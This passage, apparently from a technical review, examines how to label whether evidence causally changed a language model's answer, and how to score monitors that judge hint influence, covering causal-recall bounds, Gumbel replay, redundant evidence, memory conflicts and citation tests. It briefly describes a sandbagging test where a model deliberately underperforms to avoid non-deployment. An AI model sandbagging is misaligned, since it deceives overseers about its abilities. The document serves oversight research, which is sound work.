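| Model follows the hint | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Model ignores the hint | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The model gives the hinted answer in 85 of 100 runs. In the other 15, it ignores the hint and guesses a different answer. The hint produced the answer in 80 of the 85 runs, but in 20 of those 80 (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 of all runs), the model would have guessed the same answer without the hint. The hint changed the answer in only the other 60, which matches the total effect.

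"Produced" and "changed" are therefore different causal labels. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, rework the example in this way and define an outcome as caused by the intervention only if it would not have occurred without it. C likewise records whether the evidence changed the answer. To learn whether the evidence produced the answer, a tester has to find out how the model reached it, which comparing answers can't show.

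A better method would not raise the 0.60 estimate to 0.80, because the rates put the maximum at 0.75. Without the hint, 25 runs in 100 give the hinted answer. With the hint, 85 do and 15 do not. So at least 10 runs would give the hinted answer either way, and the hint can have changed the outcome to the hinted answer in at most 75.

The true number of changed outcomes could be anywhere from 60 to 75, because we can't tell which run with the hint corresponds to which run without it. The table assumes that a model ignoring the hint makes the same guess it would have made without one. If the two guesses were unrelated, the hint would move about 64 runs in 100 to the hinted answer (0.75 × 0.85) and about 4 away from it (0.25 × 0.15), which still gives a difference of 60.

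### Scoring a monitor when single runs have no label

To test a monitor on these runs, Guan and colleagues show it what the model wrote and ask whether the hint influenced the answer. They tell the monitor that the hint was present even when it was not, because otherwise the monitor might base its answer on the description of the prompt instead of the model's output.

Since the runs have no individual labels, the researchers check how often the monitor flags them. The monitor gets a full sensitivity score if it flags at least the minimum attributable fraction of the hinted answers, and a proportionally lower score if it flags fewer. In the example, it gets the full score if it flags any 60 of the 85.

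Fu and colleagues show how much this can hide. They define causal recall as the share of changed outcomes that the monitor flags. Suppose the hint changed 60 of the 85 answers and the monitor flags 60. Those may be exactly the 60 that changed, or they may be the 25 that the model would have given anyway plus only 35 that changed. The monitor would get full marks either way, but in the second case its causal recall would be 58%.

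If F is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, Fu and colleagues prove that causal recall lies between these limits:

- It is at least (F + R − 1)/R, or zero if that is negative.
- It is at most F/R, or 1 if that is larger.

The sensitivity measure in *Monitoring Monitorability* is the upper limit. The proof requires only that the behaviour be more common with the hint, not that the hint push every run in the same direction. According to Fu and colleagues, an OpenAI research note of October 2026 derives equivalent limits.

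The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained several models to describe in their reasoning how added information affected their answers. In one test, where the prompt suggested an answer to a logic problem, a score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points after training, while one based on the lower limit fell by 6.22. Judged by the upper score alone, the model would have seemed easier to monitor after training. The limits mostly agreed across the study, with the average upper score rising in all 27 combinations of model, training method and monitor, and the average lower score rising in 26.

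The distinction between "produced" and "changed" matters here too. A monitor that flagged exactly the 80 answers the hint produced would catch all 60 that the hint changed, but its other 20 flags would count as false alarms under C, even though the model followed the hint in those runs. If a tester asks the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer but scores it on whether the hint changed the answer, correct responses can be counted as errors.

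The limits move closer together when the behaviour is rarer without the evidence. More runs improve the estimates of F and R but don't narrow the gap between the limits. If a model names clindamycin in 2% of runs without the allergy line and 90% with it, the line changed at least 88 of every 90 clindamycin answers. If the rate without the line is zero, the line changed all of them, and the tester can write C = 1 for every run that names clindamycin. Guan and colleagues recommend open-ended questions over multiple choice because a model is less likely to give a particular answer by luck.

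A monitor might still take a shortcut and flag every run that mentions the hint and gives the hinted answer. Guan and colleagues wrote cases by hand in which the run did both, but the hint was not the reason for the answer. Their monitor rarely flagged these cases, so it was probably doing more than matching words.

### Replaying the same random numbers

If a tester could repeat a run with the same random draws but different evidence, she could label whether the evidence changed the answer in that run. *Monitoring Monitorability* doesn't attempt this, but *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to do it, building on a known sampling method called the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible next token, a program draws a random number from the bell-like Gumbel distribution and adds it to the model's score for that token. It then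 picks the token with the highest total. The picks follow exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but all the randomness is in a list of numbers that the program can save.

To label a run, the tester saves the random numbers used to choose the answer, changes the evidence, and has the model choose again with the same numbers. Suppose the model gives amoxicillin a score of 1 and clindamycin a score of 0 without the allergy line, and scores of 0 and 2 with it. If these are the only options, the model names clindamycin in about 27% of runs without the line and 88% with it. Three runs might go as follows.

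| Random numbers (amoxicillin, clindamycin) | Totals without the line | Totals with the line | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.9 | 1.3, 0.9: amoxicillin | 0.3, 2.9: clindamycin | 1 |
| −0.2, 1.5 | 0.8, 1.5: clindamycin | −0.2, 3.5: clindamycin | 0 |
| 2.9, 0.1 | 3.9, 0.1: amoxicillin | 2.9, 2.1: amoxicillin | 0 |

In both of the top two rows, a tester running an ordinary experiment would see the answer clindamycin when the line is present. The replay shows that the line changed the answer in only one of those rows.

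The method can also start from a finished text. Ravfogel and colleagues infer random numbers that would have led the model to write the text, then change the model and generate the text again from the same numbers. They found that common ways of editing a model had side effects. For example, an edit aimed at gender altered unrelated sentences. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *Gumbel Machine* to improve student essays. They recover random numbers that fit the student's essay, change the prompt to request a higher mark and replay the numbers, so the new version stays close to the student's own.

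These single-run labels depend on the sampling method as well as on the model. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that two mechanisms can give identical rates in every experiment and still differ in what a particular run would have done. For example, a program might draw a random whole number from 1 to 100. With the allergy line, it names clindamycin if the number is above 12, which happens 88% of the time. Without the line, it could name clindamycin for numbers above 73 or for numbers up to 27, and the rate would be 27% either way. Under the first rule, the line changes 61 of the 100 possible runs, all from amoxicillin to clindamycin. Under the second, it changes 73 runs to clindamycin and 12 to amoxicillin. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel method as simple and long used in research on human choice, but they accept that other methods are possible.

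If the deployed system samples this way and the tester replays the random numbers it actually used, C records what that system would have done. If the tester only assumes that it samples this way, the label is partly a convention. Fu and colleagues warn that setting the same random seed is not enough, because it doesn't prove that the program used the same numbers at the same points. Long answers add another difficulty because each saved number belongs to a position in the text. If the evidence leads the model to add one word early in its reasoning, every later number applies to a different part of the argument, and the two runs may diverge for reasons that have little to do with the content of the evidence.

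### Removing part of a patient's record

Most datasets label the whole case, meaning one question, one contrast and one model, rather than a single run. One of the tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* resembles the allergy note. Guan and colleagues give the model anonymized patient data, divided into sections such as laboratory tests, demographics and medical history, and ask for a diagnosis. Clinicians had already recorded their own. The researchers remove one section, run the model repeatedly, then restore the section and run the model again. If the chosen behaviour is giving the clinicians' diagnosis, the total effect is the increase in how often the model gives that diagnosis when the section is restored.

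A second version adds the patient's own opinion about the diagnosis, which the researchers always make correct. Accuracy could therefore rise because the model uses the symptoms well or because it defers to the patient.

Guan and colleagues score a monitor only on cases where the total effect is above zero, which makes sense for their purpose because a monitor can't detect an influence that didn't occur. But this excludes cases where a model ignores a section that should have changed its diagnosis, the equivalent of the ignored allergy note. A tester who wants to compare N with C has to keep those cases.

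The rule also includes cases where the evidence had no effect. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that they run each version 30 times, and that about half of all cases with no true effect will show a positive one by chance. For example, if a model gives a certain diagnosis in half of its runs whether or not it sees the section, the measured difference will typically be off by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

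Keeping only the cases with a large measured effect tends to select those where the effect looked large by chance, so the measured effects will be too high. To avoid this, the researchers split the runs, using 60% to decide whether a case qualifies and the other 40% to score the monitor. A chance result in the first group has no influence on the second. However, 18 runs of each version can detect only strong effects. For a behaviour that occurs about half the time, the difference has to be roughly 30 percentage points before a case qualifies, so many cases where the evidence had a real but modest effect will drop out.

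### Two thresholds and a gap

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, label thousands of cases automatically with a system called CHIVE. CHIVE starts from real conversations between users and chatbots and samples 30 responses to each prompt. A second model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find out what causes the behaviour, sampling new responses each time.

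In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short piece of code that returns a random number from 2 to 11. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The names had apparently misled the model.

CHIVE turns such results into claims that a specific edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less, and they discard claims in between. The parameter names changed the error rate by 83 points, so that claim is labelled true. The false claims also come from edits the agent chose to try, which makes them harder to dismiss than claims about random edits.

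The gap between the thresholds makes labels less likely to be wrong by chance. Suppose an edit raises the true share of responses showing a behaviour from 45% to 55%. With 30 responses to each version, the measured change would reach 30 points about 8% of the time, and a single cut-off at 30 would label those claims true. The measured change would reach 50 points less than 0.2% of the time.

Leaving out edits with moderate effects also makes a monitor look better than it would in use. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 edits have clear effects or almost none, and the other 400 have moderate effects. A monitor that is right about 90% of the first group and 60% of the second would score 90% on the filtered dataset, which includes only the first group, and 78% on all 1,000. Some of that difference would come from errors in the labels for moderate effects, which would lower even a perfect monitor's score,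 and the rest would come from the monitor's own mistakes. Two monitors that differ only in how well they judge moderate effects would get the same score on the filtered dataset.

Karvonen and colleagues used the filtered claims to test interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. Clean labels may be more useful than a realistic mix for this kind of comparison. Tests of a monitor that will run in a hospital should also include the middle cases, where evidence has a moderate effect, because these may be common in practice and a dataset without them can't show how the monitor handles them. The tester could record the measured change as a number and have the monitor estimate it, or report results for the middle cases separately.

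CHIVE's quality filters also remove cases such as a story whose main character changes from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a minor edit to the prompt. The edit changed the output, so C = 1 if the name counts as the answer, but Karvonen and colleagues don't expect anyone to be able to predict such an effect. They report that their main conclusions hold without the filters.

### Using the same contrast for both labels

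To compare N with C, a tester has to use the same contrast for both. For example, VitaminC has an old sentence that supports the claim that spayed animals gain weight and a new sentence that refutes it. Suppose a model already doubts the claim and responds to each sentence just as an ideal reasoner with the same doubts would.

| Contrast | N | C |
|---|---|---|
| Old sentence or new sentence | 1 | 1 |
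| New sentence or no sentence | 0 | 0 |

The labels agree in both rows. But a tester could take N from the dataset, which swaps the sentences, and measure C by deleting the new sentence. She would then get N = 1 and C = 0, and record that the model had ignored its evidence even though it made no error.

The same mistake is easy to make with a patient's chart. Deleting the line about a severe penicillin allergy is a different contrast from replacing "severe" with "mild". A model that recommends clindamycin for every patient with a penicillin allergy will change its answer when the line is deleted, but not when the allergy becomes mild. A tester who measured C with the milder wording and took N from the deletion would wrongly conclude that the model ignores allergies, when it does respond to them but treats severe and mild ones alike.

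The two labels must also refer to the same kind of change. If a tester sets N = 1 for every nonzero rating by the emergency physicians in ER-Reason, but sets C = 1 only when the model's diagnosis changes, the labels will differ for swollen glands even if the model reasons perfectly.

### When a causal label lapses

Unlike a normative label, which can serve for many models, a causal label applies only to the model version, prompt, decoding setting (the rules for picking tokens, including temperature) and other inputs used in the experiment. If any of these changes, the tester has to run the experiment again.

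A causal label can become wrong even for the same model as training continues. Guan and colleagues test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, by telling the model that it will not be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of dangerous subjects and giving it a wrong answer that it could use. During one run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), monitors seemed to get worse at detecting the sandbagging, but Guan and colleagues later found that the model had largely stopped doing it. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the questions showed a reliable effect, so the monitors' scores mostly reflected noise. A causal label from early in that run would have been wrong for many of the same questions a few hundred steps later.

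Changing the temperature can change a label even if the model is not retrained. Suppose the allergy line raises the rate at which the model names clindamycin from 10% to 45%, and the model names amoxicillin the rest of the time. At temperature zero it names amoxicillin with and without the line, so C = 0, although the total effect under sampling is 35 percentage points. In the example with random numbers, the total effect was 61 points, but at temperature zero the answer would change every time.

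The causal label also depends on the wording of the prompt, as the experiment with reworded exam questions showed, and on the rest of the chart. If a nurse adds a second note about the same allergy, deleting the original line may no longer change the answer. A tester should therefore store each causal label with the exact model version, full input and settings that produced it. Repeating the experiment is often cheap, and most of the alternatives involve trusting a label that describes a model no longer in use. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete CHIVE investigation at one or two dollars.

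## When the answer would have been the same anyway

A patient's chart often records an important fact more than once. Suppose an admission form and a nurse's note both mention the severe penicillin allergy, and the model names clindamycin in 90% of runs when it is given at least one of these mentions and in 2% when it is given neither. Deleting either mention alone has no effect, because the other is still there. Deleting both lowers the rate by 88 percentage points.

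A tester who deletes one note at a time will record C = 0 twice and may conclude that the model ignores allergies. Both labels are correct for their contrasts, but that conclusion treats a label about one note as a label about the allergy. An ideal reasoner who lost one note would also stay with clindamycin, so N = 0 too, and the model has made no error. Testers can make the same mistake whenever something else could have supplied the answer, such as a second document, the model's memory or, with images, word patterns it learned in training.

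### Four ways to test two notes

The tester can delete one or both notes, or contradict them, for example by changing them to "tolerates penicillin". If she alters only one, the notes conflict, and a cautious model will still name clindamycin. If she alters both, the rate should fall to about 2%.

The tester can also average over subsets of the documents using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players. She starts with neither note, adds them one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the rate. She does this in both orders and averages the two changes for each note. The admission note adds 88 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 44.

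By contrast, the HotpotQA question about the singer's earlier band requires both documents. Suppose a model answers it correctly in 90% of runs when it has both and in 2% otherwise.

| Method | Effect if either document is enough | Effect if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one document | 0 points | 88 points |
| Delete both documents | 88 points | 88 points |
| Shapley value of each document | 44 points | 44 points |

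In the allergy example, single deletion would label neither note as used. Deleting or contradicting both notes would label the pair as used. The Shapley value would give each note half the credit, but it would also split the credit equally between two documents the model needs together, so it can't distinguish a redundant document from a necessary one. Single deletion can, because removing one document changes the answer when the model needs both. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026), removing either of two passages weakened the model's preference for the correct answer, as expected if the model needs both.

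Shapley values also shrink as copies multiply. With ten copies of the allergy note, each would get 8.8 points, which is below CHIVE's threshold of 15 and would count as no effect. The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because ten documents have 1,024 subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that a common shortcut assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic when a search engine found them for the same question. *MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation by scoring once how well each source supports each key point, then using those scores to calculate each source's share of the credit. These shares measure support, which may differ from the sources' effect on the model.

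None of these methods can determine which note the model relied on. The rates in the table would be the same whether it relied on the admission form, the nurse's note or both.

### Copies in real documents

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such copies are in long documents with charts and tables. In one report, a chart on page 7 gives 92% as the highest share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The same figure appears in the text of that page and twice on page 34. In the main sample, about one question in five depended on a fact with a copy that the benchmark's annotators had not marked. An AI model searched for the copies, and a check by two human reviewers suggested the true share may be nearer a third.

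The researchers then covered parts of the pages and asked four models the questions again. When the input contained a copy of the marked passage, the models kept 76–94% of their correct answers after the marked passage was covered, but only 20–53% after every known copy was covered. For 41–56% of the correct answers, covering the marked passage alone had no effect, but covering every known copy did. The newest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, kept 94% of its correct answers in the first test and 53% in the second. These figures come from only 25 to 32 correct answers per model. Covering the passages also failed a preset check for two models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, largely because some facts were still readable elsewhere. This would make the gap between the two tests look smaller than it is.

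Single deletion can do harm when a system acts on the result. One proposed safeguard covers the region a model cites and withholds the answer if the answer stays the same. Yuan and colleagues calculate that, for facts with a copy, this would withhold 86% of one model's correct answers even if the model always cited the marked passage. Single deletion can also bias a dataset. DocAttriBench, a benchmark that finds its evidence by covering parts of a page, kept 68% of the questions without a copy but only 37% of those with one, so it underrepresents the cases most likely to mislead a single-deletion test.

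Yuan and colleagues recommend finding the copies first and covering them together. Their automatic version closed 78% of the gap between covering the marked passage and covering every known copy. A cruder rule covers every block of text that contains the key number or phrase. It removed the answer at least as well, but it covered three times the area and disturbed more answers unrelated to copies.

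A model may depend on evidence that an ideal reasoner wouldn't need. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) gives models language puzzles with a set of examples and deletes examples one at a time. Deleting an example that the solution doesn't require sometimes lowered a model's score on a puzzle by as much as 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In such a case, N = 0 and C = 1. The models also gave some correct answers that the remaining examples could not support, perhaps because they had seen the puzzles in training.

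### Memory as another copy

Deleting a document from the input doesn't remove a fact the model learned in training. The model will answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany with or without the document, so C = 0 for the deletion, whether or not the model used the document. Contradiction avoids this problem by changing the document to conflict with what the model learned. If the altered document names Munich and the model answers "Munich", the document can change the answer.

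Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used this method on models that answer from retrieved passages. They replaced a number in the passages, usually a year, with a false one and asked the question again. They labelled a claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original. They also asked each question without the passages. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, could still produce the original number for 220 claims, so deleting the passages would give C = 0 for all of them. Yet for 191 of the 220, the model followed the altered passages, so C = 1 when the passages contradict the original number.

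The two labels measure different things, and neither fully establishes where the original answer came from. Deleting the passages shows whether the model could have given the answer without them. Contradicting the model's memory in the passages shows which source the model follows when the two disagree. In the original run they agreed, so the model may have recalled the number without consulting the passages. A model might also use a passage and still resist an altered version of it, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge.

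Qwen2.5-7B resisted larger alterations more often. It repeated the original year in 4.6% of the cases the researchers could label when they moved years by 2 to 5, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200. With the default alteration of 18 to 40 years, a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave both the false year and the true one and disputed the source in about a quarter of cases.

Researchers who alter the evidence also have to change every copy of the original answer. At first, the researchers altered the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029. If a model read the title and answered 2016, its answer was counted as coming from memory. Correcting this and dropping questions that contained the number roughly halved the measured rate of answers from memory.

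### Deleting whatever the model cites

Deng and colleagues developed a test, Fact-Ablated Evaluation (FAE), that deletes evidence repeatedly and compares the model's responses with an ideal. It works as follows:

1. The model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It judges the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and cites the sentences that justify its verdict.
2. The tester deletes the cited sentences and asks for a new verdict.
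3. The tester repeats this for four rounds in total, each time deleting whatever the model has just cited.

The test uses only claims whose correct verdict, given the full text, is "supported" or "refuted". On the ideal path, the model starts with that verdict, switches to "not enough information" after the first deletion and stays there.

Let a₀ be the share of claims for which the model gives the original correct verdict before any deletion, and aᵣ the share after r rounds. Let gᵣ = aᵣ/a₀, and let R be the number of rounds, here 4. The three scores are:

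- Immediate sensitivity: IS = 1 − g₁
- End-state retention: ER = 1 − g_R
- Ideal offset: IO = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_R)/R

Higher is better for all three, although "retention" and "offset" suggest the opposite. On FEVER, for example, GPT-4o-mini began with 87.2% of verdicts correct. After one deletion, it still gave the original verdict for about 39.3% of claims, so IS = 1 − 39.3/87.2, or about 0.55. After four deletions, that share was about 19.0%, so ER is about 0.78. The average over the four rounds was 28.7%, so IO is about 0.71. IO doesn't divide by a₀, so models score higher if they seldom give a definite verdict, and a model that answered "not enough information" to every claim would get a perfect IO.

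Deng and colleagues tested four models on FEVER and on collections of claims about science, climate and COVID-19. They also trained one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. Each cell below gives IS, ER and IO, multiplied by 100.

| Model | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55, 78, 71 | 63, 99, 87 | 75, 97, 93 | 66, 97, 86 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 75, 98, 91 | 76, 98, 92 | 74, 97, 94 | 71, 96, 89 |
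| Qwen-2.5-32B | 67, 95, 85 | 74, 100, 92 | 80, 100, 96 | 69, 100, 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44, 68, 63 | 48, 93, 76 | 37, 73, 71 | 45, 93, 74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training | 11, 11, 14 | 10, 15, 23 | 4, 8, 20 | 9, 18, 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REAL training | 99, 100, 100 | 92, 100, 98 | 96, 100, 99 | 93, 100, 98 |

Before the extra training, the models kept between 20% and 63% of their accuracy after the first deletion. Outside FEVER, most had lost nearly all of it by the fourth. If memory alone had sustained the verdicts that survived the first deletion, further deletions should have made little difference. Many of those verdicts may therefore have rested on other evidence in the text, or the model may have cited the wrong sentence. Memory is a more likely explanation on FEVER, whose claims come from Wikipedia and where GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B kept many of their verdicts through the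 last deletion. The models rarely switched between "supported" and "refuted" (under 3% in every test), so accuracy fell mostly because they changed their answers to "not enough information".

Ordinary training, in which every example included the evidence, raised Llama's initial accuracy on FEVER from 83.1% to 96.2% but lowered its IS from 44 to 11. The model became far less responsive to the loss of its evidence because no training example had required it to withdraw a verdict.

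REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning) trains the model on each example twice. The target is the correct verdict and its evidence when the model sees the full text, and "not enough information" with no citation when the evidence has been deleted. Training minimizes the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model assigns to the two targets. The deletions are valid only if no supporting sentence is left behind, so Deng and colleagues first searched for evidence that the annotators had missed.

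The trained model almost always withdrew its verdict on FEVER, and the habit carried over to the three collections it had not trained on. It still had an accuracy of 95.7% on FEVER. On Climate-FEVER its accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary training, so the habit may have reduced the number of correct verdicts there. Because REAL teaches almost exactly what FAE measures, the high scores show that the model learned the rule, but not how much its first verdict depends on the text.

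### Is the ideal path fair to a model that knows the fact?

FAE measures the causal effect on a model's verdict of deleting the evidence it cites. Calling one response ideal adds a normative standard. That standard sets N = 1 for the first deletion, which assumes the ideal reasoner has no other grounds for the verdict, either in the remaining text or in her background knowledge K.

One of Deng and colleagues' examples is the claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London". Once the sentence about the band's origins is removed from the text, a reasoner who knows the band should still answer "supported" if asked whether the claim is true, but "not enough information" if asked whether the text establishes it. The prompt they show includes the instruction to verify the claim "strictly against the provided evidence", so the model should answer the second question. FAE is therefore a fair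 test of whether a model follows that instruction, provided no other supporting sentence remains.

Deng and colleagues' causal conclusion, that untrained models rely more on memory than on the evidence, is harder to defend. Two models could both know where Queen formed, yet one bases its first verdict on the sentence and falls back on memory when the sentence is removed, while the other never uses the text. Both keep answering "supported", so they get the same score. Changing "London" to "Manchester" would separate them, because only the model that reads the text would switch to "refuted". Qwen2.5-7B followed an altered passage on 191 claims despite knowing the original number, which suggests that models often respond to the text even when they could answer from memory.

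In the Queen example, the model kept its verdict after the deletion and cited an unrelated sentence, which is wrong whichever question it was answering. A model that kept its verdict but admitted relying on memory would have disobeyed the instruction without misleading the reader. FAE's three scores don't distinguish these two cases, so a tester should count them separately.

Some benchmarks apply the opposite standard. *Evidence-RL* (2026) describes test questions that come with a blank picture. One asks for the mass of a cement truck and offers 20 tons, 20 pounds and 20 ounces. When a model chose 20 tons from general knowledge, the benchmark marked it correct. After it was trained to rely on the image, the model replied that it could not determine the answer from the image, and the benchmark marked it wrong.

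### Images and habits of language

Vision-language models can often guess the answer to a question about an image from what is usually true, for example that kitchens have sinks and ostriches have two legs. They fall back on these associations when the visual evidence is missing or when they fail to use it.

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing without Looking* with yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. They chose pictures that contained the object and used an image editor to replace it with something unrelated. The correct answer changed from "yes" to "no", so the rate of "yes" answers should have been 0. Across six models and 117 pictures, the rate ranged from 0.27 for Qwen3-VL-4B to 0.63 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

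The models did use the pictures. With an all-black image, their accuracy on the benchmark was close to chance, so the wording of the question alone was not enough. The rest of the scene probably helped, since a baseball field makes a baseball glove likely even after the editor has removed it. Covering the object's exact outline in black left the rate of "yes" answers between 0.67 and 0.94, while covering a box around it lowered the rate to between 0.44 and 0.84. The normative label is less certain for these deletions than for the replacement, because a reasoner could recognize a glove from its black silhouette.

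When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an option, six of seven models never chose it for a black image, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred images in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects had disappeared, and counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step. Averaged over twelve benchmarks, 28.7% to 48.1% of answers never changed, depending on the model. Checking only the last step would raise the range to 45.2% to 57.6%, because some answers change and later return. A model that guessed independently between "yes" and "no" at each step would match its first answer throughout only once in 128 times.

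But guesses about blurred images need not be independent. On a yes/no benchmark called RePOPE, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. A model could produce roughly this pattern by looking carefully at every clear image and answering "no" by default whenever an image is too blurred to see. Its original "no" answers would stay the same after blurring because the default acts as a backup, and most would be correct because the model had looked at the clear images. C = 0 would be the right label for blurring those images, but it would be wrong to infer that the model had never looked at them.

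Matched pairs of images provide clearer evidence, because the new image supports a different answer. Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs in which an edit changes the correct count, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but in only 6 of the altered ones. For 131 of those 138 images, it gave the same answer when shown the altered version. These 131 cases are discordant, with N = 1 and C = 0. Rewording the question hardly helped, and the model still gave the old answer in 120 of 132 cases.

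### How far the evidence moved the answer

In the test with random numbers, the allergy line raised clindamycin's lead over amoxicillin in the model's scores by 3, from −1 to 2. Suppose the model also has a habit of naming clindamycin, which adds the same amount to that lead in both runs.

| Habit's addition to clindamycin's lead | Lead without and with the line | Clindamycin rate without and with the line | Total effect | C at temperature zero |
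|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 and 2 | 27% and 88% | 61 points | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 4 | 73% and 98% | 25 points | 0 |
| 5 | 4 and 7 | 98.2% and 99.9% | 1.7 points | 0 |

The line has the same influence on the scores in every row. At temperature zero, the model's answer changes only if the lead crosses zero, so a strong enough habit can keep the answer the same despite that influence. The yes/no label can't distinguish a model whose answer stays the same for this reason from one unaffected by the line, whose shift would be 0. A graded label can, but the tester has to choose a scale. The total effect is more useful for predicting what patients will be prescribed, and the shift in scores for finding out whether the evidence played any part in the model's decision.

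Real models show the same pattern. For each picture, Lan and colleagues subtracted the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes". Covering or replacing the object reduced this margin but often left it above zero, so the answer was still "yes". In Zhou and colleagues' matched images, the edit moved the model's scores towards the new count by about 0.30 on average. This multiplies the odds of the new count against the old one by about 1.35, which was seldom enough to change the answer. The new count could often be read from the model's middle layers, but changes made before the final layers had little effect on the output.

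A drop in a model's support for its answer may also come from the disturbance of editing the image. *Evidence-RL* controls for this by comparing regions. It neutralizes the region that should contain the evidence, replacing the model's internal representation of each patch with an average of its neighbours, and does the same to several irrelevant regions of similar area. For each region, the score s is the fall in the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer. The evidence margin is

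m = tanh[(s for the relevant region − mean s for the irrelevant regions) / (standard deviation of s for the irrelevant regions + ε)]

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and tanh squeezes the result to between −1 and 1. When a box around a random object took the place of the relevant region, the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015, so the method was detecting more than the disturbance.

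This graded measure can separate responses with identical answers. In one example, two responses correctly gave the number of wheels on a car as four. The first was based on the usual layout of two wheels at the front and two at the rear, while the second was based on the one front wheel, two rear wheels and spare visible in the image. The first scored 0.18 and the second 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1 based on the margin. *Evidence-RL* includes these scores in a training reward so that training favors correct answers that depend on the image.

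However, m measures how clearly the relevant region stands out, not how much it affects the answer. If neutralizing the relevant region lowers the log-probability by only 0.05, and neutralizing three irrelevant regions lowers it by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, m is close to 1. It would be almost the same if the first drop were 2 instead of 0.05. A tester who wants a graded causal label should also keep the values of s.

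Even with graded labels, it is still necessary to choose the right contrast. If the nurse's note fully replaces the admission note, deleting either one doesn't change the scores. Deletion has the same limit when a claim may come from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues deleted one passage at a time and measured how much the probability of each claim fell. The size of the drop was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing claims that followed the passages from claims that came from memory.

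## How often the two labels disagree in citations, search and tool use

Evidence can change things other than the answer, such as which source an assistant cites. Suppose the chart again contains two notes about the penicillin allergy, and the assistant names clindamycin and cites the admission form. A tester deletes the admission form. The assistant still names clindamycin but now cites the nurse's note, so C = 0 for the answer and C = 1 for the citation. An ideal reasoner would have responded the same way, so N = 0 for the answer and N = 1 for the citation.

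The more often N and C differ, the more it matters which label a tester uses to score a monitor. The published rates count different kinds of disagreement, so an average of them would mean very little. Researchers have measured how evidence affects answers, citations, a search agent's next query, and actions such as refunds. They have also used different substitutes for the ideal reasoner, some much better than others.

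### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This definition requires a positive support label and C = 1 for the answer, but it does not require N = 1.

It is hard to observe whether a document affected a statement, so the researchers tested what they take to be a consequence of the definition, that adding irrelevant material to the input should not move the citation if the answer stays the same. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and ran the model again.

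The bare phrase contains no information about penguins, so an ideal reasoner would not cite the altered passage because of it. The "should" label for the citation is therefore N = 0. The "did" label records whether the model cites the altered passage for the old statement. The model did so in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the altered passage came from an unrelated source, in 57% when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 55% when the model had already cited the passage for something else.

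Wallat and colleagues summarize this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57%" of citations. The 57% is how often the model cited a passage after a phrase was planted in it, in the condition where this happened most. Readers could mistake it for the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The figure also excludes reruns in which the model no longer made the original statement, which were 30–37% of the total. Wallat and colleagues did not run a comparison to show how often the model would have cited the same passages without the phrase.

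### The no-planting control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with that comparison added. Their baseline model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they drew about 500 questions from each of four datasets. The prompt required exactly one citation at the end of every sentence. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters, added them to the end of another passage and ran the model again at temperature zero. Then they found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original and checked which passage it cited.

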